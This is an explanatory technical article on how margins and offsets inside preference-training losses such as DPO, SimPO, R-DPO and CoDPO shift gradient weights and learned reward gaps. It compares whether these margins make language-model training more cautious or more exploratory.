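# Margins in preference losses: do they make language-model training more cautious or more exploratory?

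## Preference losses and where a margin enters them

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. It usually follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and instruction tuning, in which it learns to answer requests by imitating examples.

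A loss function takes the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers being compared and returns a number, which training reduces. Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of these losses, and many include an extra number in the comparison, usually called a margin. A margin can be a constant that requires a wider lead for the better answer, a correction for length, or a penalty on uncertain answers. Some researchers think these numbers make a model more cautious, while others reverse the sign to try to make it explore. Judging either view requires first understanding the loss without a margin.

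### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w and l for winner and loser). The label can come from a person who read both answers, but Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the popular datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model rating answers that other models wrote. Two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on pairs in which the chosen answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family.

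A label of this kind gives the winner but not the size of the win. The usual bridge from labels to quality is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that answer a beats answer b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change them.

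Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them with a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single score for a prompt and an answer. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded labels by minimizing −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the dataset. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

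In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so developers also penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

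*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, starts from the same objective as RLHF, and its derivation takes five lines. In what follows, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Both depend on the prompt, which the notation leaves out.

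1. The objective is to maximize the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y that the model writes. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference.
2. The best possible model is π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.
3. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
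4. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference of two rewards appears, so the term β log Z, which is the same for both answers, cancels.
5. What remains is the DPO loss on a pair: −log σ(g), with g = β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

Only line 2 takes some thought. Lambert derives it by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the formula in line 2. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the formula is the optimum. Line 4 matters most in practice, because Z is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it.

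The implicit reward of an answer y is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and g is the reward gap between the two answers in a pair. Training widens g, and the language model serves as its own reward model.

DPO measures each gap relative to the reference model. When training begins, π equals π_ref, so every gap is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69, even a pair on which the model strongly favours the rejected answer. The loss then falls as the model shifts toward the chosen answer relative to the reference, even if it still favours the rejected one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that, after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

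β sets the price of movement. Take a reward gap of 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance of winning. With β = 0.5 the model reaches it by raising the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of e^4, about 55, relative to the reference. With β = 0.1 the factor is e^20, or nearly half a billion. That is less wild than it sounds for answers hundreds of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), since small changes at each token multiply. Still, a small β lets the model travel much further before the loss flattens out.

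### Fixed data, new data and uncertain estimates

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of pairs. Online training repeatedly samples new answers from the current model, gets them labelled and trains on the result. Some set-ups fall in between. For part of their experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model, used a scoring model to pick the best and the worst, and trained on those pairs without refreshing them as the model changed.

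How to handle uncertainty depends on whether new data will arrive. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one prompt and two answers, in which the answer with the slightly higher estimated reward also has a much less certain estimate.

| | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
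|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.1 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| Answer B | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

A method that maximizes the estimate chooses A, and Barla and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO would too. A pessimistic method ranks answers by the low end of the range and chooses B, whose low end is 0.9 against A's 0.3. An optimistic method ranks them by the high end and chooses A, whose high end is 1.9 against B's 1.1. Although plain maximization and the optimistic method both choose A, plain maximization ignores the uncertainty, while the optimistic method counts it in A's favour. The optimistic method would still choose A if A's estimate fell to 0.9 with a range just as wide.

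Pessimism means lowering the estimated value of an answer in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is. It is standard in offline training, where nothing will correct a mistake about A. Optimism means raising the estimated value of uncertain answers so that the model tries them. It suits online training because the next round of labels will show if A is bad, though the model will produce a few poor answers along the way. Both need a measure of uncertainty, which is hard to get for a large neural network. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a common workaround, which is to train five reward models independently and subtract the variance of their scores.

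Conservatism is a broader term that covers any limit on how far training moves a model from its reference or its data. The KL penalty in DPO's objective is conservative but not pessimistic in this sense, because it depends on distance from the reference. Two answers at the same distance get the same penalty, regardless of how much can be learned about either from the data.

### Three places for an offset

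The DPO loss, −log σ(g), is high when the reward gap g is negative, meaning the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero and approaches zero as the gap grows. Subtracting a positive number m inside the sigmoid shifts the loss curve m units to the right, so a pair needs a gap larger by m for the same loss. Adding m shifts the curve to the left, so a smaller gap is enough. Whether the model ends up with a larger gap after training is a separate question. Some papers subtract their offset and others add it, and both call it a margin, so the direction of the shift is a safer guide than the printed sign.

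A label-tied offset always applies to the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, whichever answer was chosen. The simplest is the constant γ that Meng and colleagues subtract from this gap in SimPO, typically between 0.5 and 1.5. SimPO uses no reference model, and its implicit reward is β times the answer's average log probability per token.

In the earlier method SLiC-HF, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) also used a constant margin, δ, which they set to 1.0. Their loss is a hinge: it falls linearly as the log probability of the chosen answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, and stays at zero once the difference exceeds δ. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), notes that δ can also vary with the prompt. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the sigmoid with the squared distance from a target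 gap, so overshooting the target is penalized as much as falling short by the same amount.

An offset tied to the label can vary from pair to pair. For Meta's Llama 2, annotators marked how much better the preferred answer was, and the developers subtracted a larger margin in the reward model's loss for a clearer win. According to Lambert, they dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. An offset can also shift the loss to the left. PEPO, a method from Barla and colleagues, does this by training several models on separate parts of the data and adding a positive number λ inside the sigmoid for each model on every pair.

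An **answer-tied offset** is the difference between a number attached to one answer and a number attached to the other. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) base this number on length. Their method, R-DPO, adds α times the length of the chosen answer minus α times the length of the rejected one. With α = 0.01, a value from their dialogue experiments, a chosen answer of 180 tokens and a rejected one of 80 produce an offset of +1, a left shift. If the annotator had picked the shorter answer, the offset would have been −1, a right shift, whereas SimPO's constant would have been the same in both cases.

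The plus sign follows from the derivation above, though it looks odd in a method meant to discourage long answers. Suppose the labels reflect a reward r, but the developer wants the model to maximize r minus some penalty p. Line 3 then becomes r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + p(y) + β log Z, and the sigmoid contains g + p(y_w) − p(y_l). If people chose the longer answer partly because it was longer, the penalty terms account for that part of their choice, and the model's own gap only has to account for the rest.

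Any penalty on individual answers can replace p. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) subtract an uncertainty u from the reward and obtain the offset u(y_w) − u(y_l), the form that *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* had derived the year before. They were concerned that when both answers are very uncertain, the two uncertainties can cancel and leave no offset. They also considered the sum of the uncertainties, which does not cancel. The sum stays the same when the label flips, so this variant belongs with the label-tied offsets.

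ODPO falls between answer-tied and label-tied margins. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract α·f(s_w − s_l), where s is an outside score for each answer and f is an increasing function. If f leaves the difference unchanged, the offset is answer-tied, and by the algebra above it works as a bonus for high-scoring answers. But if the labels in a dataset always agree with the scores, the difference is never negative, so the offset only shifts the loss to the right, like a label-tied margin of varying size.

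**Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO)**, from November 2026, applies the same algebra to an arbitrary cost, with an offset that changes during training. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) study data in which the preference label often disagrees with a second criterion, such as brevity or correctness. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the preferred answer is the longer one in 57% of pairs. In pairs they built from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the label favours the more detailed explanation, and the preferred answer is wrong 71% of the time. Training on pairs where the label and the criterion conflict raises the cost, while training on the remaining pairs lowers it.

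Before training, CoDPO divides the total cost difference across matching pairs by the total across conflict pairs. If the ratio is 1 or more, the matching pairs should offset the conflict pairs without intervention, and the method falls back on plain DPO. If the ratio is below 1, as it is for HelpSteer2 (0.71) and GSM8K (0.40), CoDPO gives conflict pairs less weight and adds βλ(c_w − c_l) inside the sigmoid, where c is the cost of an answer. The added term shifts the loss curve left for a conflict pair, so that the pair pushes the model less, and right for a matching pair, so that it pushes more. The strength λ starts at a tenth of a ceiling computed from the data. Every 500 steps, CoDPO estimates the expected cost on the training pairs and raises λ by another tenth of the ceiling if that cost has risen. Plain DPO would give the same offset if its reference model were tilted against costly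 answers by multiplying each π_ref(y) by exp(−λc(y)) and rescaling.

CoDPO is a clear example of an answer-tied shift, but most of the evidence for it supports its weights rather than its offset. On HelpSteer2, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, plain DPO raised the expected answer length by 59 characters. The rise was 20 characters with the weights alone and 18.7 with the offset added. With two of the three other base models that Liu and Yan tried on HelpSteer2, the offset made no visible difference. On GSM8K, the probability of a wrong answer rose by 0.129 under plain DPO, 0.105 with the weights and 0.082 with both, so the offset contributed about as much as the weights. Liu and Yan calculated all these figures from the model's probabilities for the two stored answers in each pair, not from newly written text.

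**Separate terms.** A loss can also include a term outside the sigmoid. Besides its margin, SLiC-HF adds −λ log π(y_ref), which keeps the probability of a good target text high. The target can be a human-written reference or the best of several sampled answers, and Zhao and colleagues found little difference between them. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), an online method from 2024, adds a term of the opposite sign, α log π(ỹ), where ỹ is an answer sampled from the reference model. Since training minimizes the sum, this term makes the reference model's typical answers less likely and leaves more probability for others. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), from the same year, uses a similar term with a plus sign for online training and a minus sign for offline training.

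It matters where the addition is made. An offset inside the sigmoid does not depend on the weights being trained, so it can change the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. A separate loss term adds its own gradient, which persists after the model has learned the pair and can affect answers that appear in no pair.

In the table, g is DPO's reward gap, n is length in tokens, and the subscripts w and l mark the chosen and rejected answers. The Llama 2 entry is for its reward model, whose score is r. The separate terms in XPO and VPO apply to sampled answers, ỹ and y′.

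| Method | Loss | Kind | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − log π_w + log π_l) − λ log π(y_ref) | label-tied, plus a separate term | right |
| Llama 2 reward model | −log σ(r_w − r_l − m) | label-tied, varies by pair | right |
| IPO | (g/β − 1/(2τ))² | label-tied | right (moves the target gap) |
| SimPO | −log σ((β/n_w) log π_w − (β/n_l) log π_l − γ) | label-tied | right |
| PEPO | −log σ(g + λ), λ > 0 | label-tied | left |
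| ODPO | −log σ(g − α·f(s_w − s_l)) | answer-tied if f is linear | right when the chosen answer scores higher |
| R-DPO | −log σ(g + α(n_w − n_l)) | answer-tied | left when the chosen answer is longer, otherwise right |
| Uncertainty-penalized DPO | −log σ(g + u_w − u_l) | answer-tied | left when the chosen answer is less certain, otherwise right |
| CoDPO | −(pair weight) · log σ(g + βλ(c_w − c_l)) | answer-tied | left when the chosen answer costs more, otherwise right |
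| XPO | −log σ(g) + α log π(ỹ) | separate term | no shift; lowers π(ỹ) |
| VPO | −log σ(g) ± αβ log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) | separate term | no shift; lowers π(y′) online, raises it offline |

The direction of a shift does not show its purpose. PEPO shifts the curve left on every pair, with pessimism as its stated aim. Uncertainty-penalized DPO has the same aim but shifts the curve left or right, depending on which answer is less certain. SimPO shifts it right by the same amount on every pair and uses no uncertainty estimate. This leaves open which of these offsets make training cautious, which make it exploratory, and which do neither.

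## What a shift does to the gradient and to the learned gap

Whether a shift makes training more cautious depends on how it affects the reward gap, and much of that can be worked out with short calculations. A shift changes the size of each pair's gradient at a given point in training. It can also change the gap at which training settles, depending on whether the shift is tied to the label or to the answers, and on whether annotators disagree about the pair.

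The loss is −log σ(g − m), where g is the reward gap, so a positive m shifts the loss curve to the right and a negative m shifts it to the left.

### Gradient weights

The slope of this loss with respect to g is −σ(m − g), so each training step pushes the gap wider with a strength of σ(m − g). This strength is the pair's gradient weight, and it lies between 0 and 1.

| Current gap g | Right shift, m = 1 | No shift | Left shift, m = −1 |
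|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 2 (right order) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The right shift raises the weight on every pair, but the relative weights matter more. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that optimizers such as Adam adjust for the overall size of the gradients, so multiplying all of them by the same number barely changes the updates. With no shift, a pair at −2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair at 2. The right shift cuts that ratio to 3.5, and the left shift raises it to 15.4. With a right shift, the model therefore keeps training on pairs it already ranks correctly, while a left shift concentrates training on its mistakes.

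*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models with a margin and argues that the margin directs the model toward harder pairs, because a pair's weight stays at 0.5 or more until its gap exceeds the margin. The threshold is correct, but a constant margin increases the weight proportionally more for easy pairs. Raising m from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 1.08 at a gap of −2 and by 2.3 at a gap of 2. *APLOT*'s method can still favour hard pairs because its margin is larger when the two answers are similar in meaning and the model scores them close together.

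The scale factor β controls how abruptly the weight falls. For SimPO, Wu and colleagues write the weight as σ(β(γ − M)), where M is the chosen answer's average log probability per token minus the rejected answer's, and γ is the original SimPO margin divided by β. In their runs with Llama 3 8B, β was 10 and γ was 0.3, so the shift inside the sigmoid was 3. The weight is then 0.95 at M = 0, 0.50 at M = 0.3 and 0.05 at M = 0.6. With β = 1 and the same γ, it would fall only from 0.57 to 0.43 over that range.

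As β grows, the weight approaches 1 for pairs whose gap is below γ and 0 for pairs whose gap is above it. RePO uses these 0-or-1 weights directly, so only pairs with a gap below the margin contribute to training. In one run, the share of pairs with no gradient rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400.

### A constant shift with noisy labels

To find where training stops, suppose that many annotators compare the same two answers, A and B, and choose A with probability p. Let g be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. A label-tied shift applies to whichever answer the annotator chose, so the average loss is

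−p · log σ(g − m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g − m).

When an annotator chooses A, the pair pushes g up with weight σ(m − g). When an annotator chooses B, it pushes g down with weight σ(m + g). The pushes balance when p · σ(m − g) = (1 − p) · σ(m + g), which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = (1 + e^(g − m)) / (1 + e^(−g − m)).

With m = 0 the right-hand side reduces to e^g, so the best gap is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the label. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, note that this is a standard result for the logistic loss. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds equal the true difference in reward. For other values of m the equation is quadratic in e^g, and its solutions include these:

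| Share of annotators choosing A | Best gap, no shift | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 2.17 |

The right shift exaggerates every preference, and the left shift understates it. Weak preferences change most in proportion to their size. The right shift stretches the 60% preference by about 80% and the 95% preference by about 30%. Neither shift reverses a preference or creates one where annotators split evenly.

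In DPO, a wider gap means more movement away from the reference model. Dividing the gap by β gives the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. With β = 0.1 and 75% agreement, the change is 11.0 with no shift, 17.8 with the right shift and 7.6 with the left shift. These changes multiply the reference model's odds of A over B by about 59,000, 55 million and 2,000, respectively. At this optimum, a constant right shift makes training less conservative, while a left shift limits movement.

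Reward models are less sensitive to the exaggeration, because ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap. Li and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in a set of 20,000 training pairs and compared reward models on three test sets. A constant margin raised average accuracy from 72.4% to 74.0%, but lowered accuracy on one set from 71.5% to 70.4%. This fits the calculation, in which the right shift changes the size of the gaps but not their order. This result does not show that the same shift is harmless in DPO, where the size of the gap determines how far the language model moves.

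### Why the shifted optimum overshoots

The shifted loss has a probabilistic interpretation that helps explain the overshoot. Amini and colleagues interpret σ(g − m) as the probability that A's score exceeds B's by more than m, after adding random noise to both scores. Likewise, σ(−g − m) is the probability that B's score exceeds A's by more than m. With a right shift, the two probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the noisy scores are within m of each other.

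Rao and Kupper's 1967 model of comparisons treats that remainder as a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) build this model into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They set the threshold at log 3, or 1.10, so that equally good answers tie half the time. If A's true reward is 1.10 higher than B's, the model predicts that A wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 10% and 40% are ties.

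If the training data include the ties and the loss has a term for them, the best gap is the true value of 1.10, because the tied pairs pull the gap toward zero. If a developer discards the ties but keeps the shift, A wins five-sixths of the remaining comparisons and the best gap rises to 2.52. Discarding both the ties and the shift gives 1.61. A constant margin on win-or-lose data therefore keeps the Rao–Kupper shift, which widens the gap, without the tie term that would counteract it. Discarding near-ties is common, and Chen and colleagues cite the DPO stages of Llama 3 and Qwen2 as examples.

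A left shift has no such interpretation. With m = −1 and g = 0, the two "probabilities" are 0.73 each and sum to 1.46, so they cannot describe mutually exclusive outcomes.

Chen and colleagues also tested the unshifted result indirectly. In their machine translation experiments, they added pairs of almost equal quality, which then made up half of the training data, and labelled the slightly better translation as chosen. Labels on such pairs should be nearly random, so the best gap is near zero. As expected, plain DPO stayed closer to the reference model with these pairs than without them. Its translations also got worse, while those from the versions with an explicit tie term did not.

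### An answer-tied offset moves the optimum by a fixed amount

Now attach a number k to each answer and subtract k(chosen) − k(rejected) inside the sigmoid. Let K be k(A) − k(B). The sigmoid then contains g − K when an annotator chooses A and −(g − K) when an annotator chooses B, so g − K takes the place of g everywhere in the ordinary DPO loss. Since the ordinary loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds, the best gap is

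g = log(p / (1 − p)) + K.

With 75% agreement, K = 1 gives a gap of 2.10 and K = −1 gives 0.10. With K = −1.5 the gap is −0.40, so the model ranks the answer that most annotators rejected higher. An answer-tied offset can therefore reverse the majority's ranking, which a constant shift cannot do at this optimum. It also affects evenly split pairs, where the best gap is K.

The offset has the same effect as a change in the reward or in the reference model. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive one from an outside rating of each answer. They add the rating, multiplied by β/β₁, to the reward in DPO's objective, where a smaller β₁ expresses more trust in the rating. The best model is then proportional to

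π_ref(y) · exp(reward/β + rating/β₁),

and the loss subtracts β/β₁ times the difference in ratings. As with CoDPO, plain DPO would produce the same result with a tilted reference model, here one proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(rating/β₁). This change of reference can be large. With β = 0.1, an offset of 1 in A's favour is equivalent to multiplying the reference model's odds of A over B by e^10, or about 22,000.

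The formula also shows that using an accurate rating can count the same evidence twice. If the rating equals the reward behind the labels and β₁ equals β, the exponent doubles, as if the developer had trained plain DPO with half the β. With unlimited labels, the rating would then add no information and would only move the model further from the reference model. Viano and colleagues prove that with finite data, accurate ratings let the model learn from fewer pairs.

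An answer-tied offset that favors the chosen answer reduces the gap the model learns, though it is easy to misread as increasing that gap. *A-IPO* (2025) adds a bonus inside the sigmoid for answers that resemble the user's inferred intent, and presents a lemma that the bonus strictly increases the preference margin whenever the chosen answer is the closer match. The lemma compares the loss with and without the bonus while holding the model fixed. Once training adjusts the model, the labels determine only the sum of the model's own gap and the bonus, as *A-IPO* also notes. With 75% agreement the sum is 1.10, so a bonus of 0.50 reduces the model's own gap to 0.60.

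### One label per pair

The results so far assume that the same two answers can receive different labels. Preference datasets usually contain only one label per pair, in which case nothing in the data pushes the gap back down. For any finite m, −log σ(g − m) keeps falling as g grows, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. The margin is not a target where the gap stops growing, because at g = m the loss is still 0.69 and the pair still has a weight of 0.5.

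Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GaugeVLM*, study this case in models that answer questions about distances and directions in images. They create rejected answers by changing the true distance or direction by a known amount, and they set each pair's margin in proportion to the error. An ordinary label does not show the size of the error, since an answer wrong by ten centimetres and one wrong by ten metres are both marked as rejected.

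They prove two lemmas about the ordinary, unshifted loss:

- If labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, with each pair's log-odds proportional to the size of the error, minimizing the loss recovers the relative size of every error. Frequent disagreement indicates a small difference and rare disagreement a large one.
- If every label is certain, the loss does not depend on the size of the errors at all. Two datasets with very different errors but the same winners have identical losses, so no method that relies on this loss alone can tell them apart.

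The second lemma means that a margin cannot be learned from noiseless win-or-lose labels, so it has to come from measurement, ratings or a developer's assumption. Adding a margin to the loss supplies that information but does not test whether it is correct.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces the hard label with a probability. If an outside score implies that A should win 75% of the time, the loss gives a weight of 0.75 to the order in which A wins and 0.25 to the reverse. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 1.10 and rises beyond it. With a hard label and a shift of 1.10, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

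If the loss has no minimum, a shift can affect the result only through the path training takes and the limits on how far training can go.

**Early stopping.** Suppose a gap starts at zero and grows at a speed equal to its gradient weight. After 10 units of time, it reaches 3.00 with m = 1, 2.18 with no shift and 1.42 with m = −1. After 100 units, it reaches 5.55, 4.57 and 3.60. The right shift produces a wider gap whenever the developer stops, and over time the difference settles at about the size of the shift. It also produces a wider gap if the developer stops at a fixed loss. For example, a loss of 0.05 requires a gap of 2.97 with no shift and 3.97 with m = 1.

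Much of this lead appears early. Once a gap g is well above the margin m, the logistic loss is almost exactly e^m · e^(−g), so the margin only multiplies the loss by a constant. Mohri and Zhong prove that, for the same reason, a margin has no effect on their guarantees when the loss is purely exponential. If every pair has reached this stage, a constant margin works like a higher learning rate, and Adam largely cancels that effect.

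**Limited capacity.** Mohri and Zhong show that a model can satisfy any finite margin if it can rank every pair correctly and scale up its scores without limit. Fine-tuning often restricts the model more than that. Suppose no gap can exceed 2. With m = 3, a pair at that limit still has a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.12 without a shift, so it keeps contributing heavily to the gradient even though its gap cannot grow.

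SA-DPO reduces the margin for answers that are similar in meaning. In experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, gaps exceeded a target margin on 72.3% of test pairs with SA-DPO, 63.0% with SimPO and 58.0% with plain DPO. Fine-tuning trained only a small number of added weights, which makes limits of this kind more likely.

Wang and colleagues get a different result by assuming that the gaps in a dataset must add up to a fixed amount. Under that assumption, only differences between margins matter, and a constant margin like SimPO's has no effect. Without margins, the best solution gives every pair the same gap. With margins, each pair gets its own margin plus an equal share of what is left. For example, if two pairs have margins of 0.2 and 0.8 and a total gap of 2 to divide, they get gaps of 0.7 and 1.3. If both margins are 0.5, each pair gets a gap of 1, the same as with no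 margin.

Real training has no fixed total, and a larger constant does widen gaps. Wu and colleagues found that raising γ in RePO increased the average gap over the training pairs. As γ rose, performance on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares models' answers to open-ended requests, improved at first and then declined.

Margins that vary can also shape the learned gaps. On scenes held out from training, Wang and colleagues found that the average gap rose steadily with the size of the error only when the margin reflected the measured error. Plain DPO produced almost the same average gap at every error size, and the pattern was weaker with constant or shuffled margins. Gradient weights at the start of training differed little, from 0.50 for a pair with no margin to 0.57 for a pair with the largest. The average gap exceeded the margin at every error size they plotted, as expected if the margin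 is not a target.

### Does a margin guarantee better rankings?

Mohri and Zhong make the stronger claim that a low loss guarantees correct rankings only if the loss includes a margin. They consider pairs of nearly identical answers, which every model of a given type scores nearly equally. The loss on such a pair is barely higher for the wrong order than for the right one, so a model can come close to the lowest possible loss and still rank the pair incorrectly.

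A right shift raises the minimum loss on a misranked pair. With m = 1, that minimum is 1.31, so an average loss of 0.13 means that the model misranks at most 10% of pairs. Without a margin, the minimum is 0.69, and an average loss of 0.069 gives the same 10% limit. The shift also raises the loss on correctly ranked pairs, so it does not always give a tighter guarantee for the same model. On the nearly identical pairs, the right and wrong orders still have almost the same loss after the shift. Mohri and Zhong account for this with an extra term in their bound, and that term can remain large.

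The theorem therefore supports margins less strongly than the word "necessary" suggests. The paper's experiments are more direct evidence. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, SA-DPO ranked 70% of the most ambiguous test pairs correctly, compared with 65% for SimPO and 59% for DPO.

### When gaps share parameters

The exact optima above all assume that training can set each gap independently, and the noisy-label results also assume unlimited labels. Viano and colleagues make the related assumption that the model can represent the best policy for any bounded reward, and note that deriving DPO from the RLHF objective already requires it. A real language model uses the same weights for every pair, so a step that widens one gap changes others.

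Even labels that are certain can behave like noisy ones if the model cannot tell the pairs apart. Suppose a model must give 100 such pairs the same gap. If 75 labels favour one kind of answer and 25 favour the other, the total loss is the same as for a single pair with 75% agreement, and the best gap is again 1.10, or 1.78 with m = 1. The noisy-label calculation can therefore apply to ordinary datasets with one label per pair, because the model generalizes patterns across pairs.

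For example, the labels in HelpSteer2 favour the longer answer 57% of the time. A model that could adjust only how much it favours length would learn a gap of 0.28 towards longer answers. A constant right shift of 1 would raise this gap to 0.52, because it amplifies any tendency in the labels, intended or not. An answer-tied penalty of 0.28 on the longer answer would remove the original 0.28 gap. On a single pair with a single label, the two kinds of offset would be indistinguishable.

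Sharing also creates a problem for constant shifts, and more flexible models do not solve it. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, which is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. With no shift, the best gaps are 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20, and the first two add up to the third. With m = 1, the best gaps are 1.78, 1.78 and 3.10, but the first two add up to 3.56. Each gap is a difference between two scores, so no set of scores can produce all three, and training has to compromise. Answer-tied offsets avoid this problem because they are also differences between scores.

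Some preferences cannot be represented by a set of scores, even without a shift. If most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking agrees with all three majorities. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the general case, in which the log-odds of the labels cannot be written as differences between scores. It distinguishes this from cases in which suitable scores exist but the model is too restricted to represent them. In either case, neither the log-odds nor the shifted formulas based on them give the gap that training will reach.

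The gap can widen because the chosen answer becomes more likely, or because both answers become less likely and the rejected one's probability falls faster. A formula for the gap is therefore not enough to predict how the chosen answer's probability changes.

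## The view that a margin records how strongly one answer is preferred

Researchers proposed most of these margins for reasons unrelated to caution or exploration. Some borrowed an argument from classification, where requiring a lead on the training examples tends to reduce errors on new ones. Others used the margin to record the size of a win, which a win-or-lose label omits. If the classification argument is right, even a constant margin should help a model rank unseen pairs, but if margins work by recording preference strength, they should help only when their sizes are roughly correct.

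### A required lead as an aid to generalization

A support vector machine, a type of classifier, draws a boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The distance leaves room for new examples to differ a little from the old ones. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, cite this tradition as a reason to use margins in preference training.

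The analogy is imperfect because a language model can often meet a margin by scaling up its gaps, without ranking new pairs any better. Scaling up scores doesn't help a support vector machine, which measures distance relative to the size of its weights. DPO may also benefit less from an added margin than the analogy suggests. Mohri and Zhong note that gradient descent on exponential losses already moves toward the solution with the widest margin, and DPO's loss is nearly exponential once a gap is large.

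Mohri and Zhong develop the classification argument furthest. Their negative result, that a low loss without a margin need not mean correct rankings, rests on three assumptions about the set of models that training can reach:

- One model in the set scores all answers equally.
- For any given pair, some model ranks it correctly.
- For any threshold, however small, there is a pair whose two scores differ by less than that threshold in every model.

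The proof puts all the data on a single pair of the last kind and counts a tie as an error. A model that gives every answer the same score is therefore wrong on that pair, even though its loss is almost minimal.

Mohri and Zhong argue that language models meet the last assumption because they are continuous functions. They also prove that plain DPO needs no margin if there are finitely many possible pairs, the labels never conflict, and the model can separate every pair and scale up its outputs. Under these conditions, a loss close enough to zero means that every pair is in the right order. So "necessary" in their abstract applies to guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution of pairs.

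Their positive result has a strict version and a practical version. The strict version covers only models that separate every pair of answers by at least γ. No continuous model can do this if it prefers A for one prompt and B for another, because the gap between A and B must pass through zero somewhere in between. The practical version puts the margin in the loss and adds a penalty to the bound when the model cannot reach the margin.

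That penalty creates a trade-off between the margin and the model's capacity, meaning here the largest gap the model can produce. Raising the margin tightens the bound only until the margin nears that capacity. The table applies the formula with β = 1 to a model that can rank every pair correctly and whose average loss ends 0.1 above the lowest it can reach. Each entry is the highest share of misranked pairs possible under the bound.

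| Largest possible gap | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 6 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31% | 46% | 69% | 84% |
| 10 | 14% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 19% |

A margin of 6 greatly helps the model with the higher limit but makes the guarantee for the other model nearly worthless. Mohri and Zhong conclude that developers of large language models, whose outputs have no fixed limit, should set the margin as high as they can while keeping training stable. In the RePO experiments, performance on AlpacaEval 2 peaked and then fell as the margin grew, which suggests a lower setting. This guarantee covers only ranking errors, so it cannot be used to predict the quality of a model's text.

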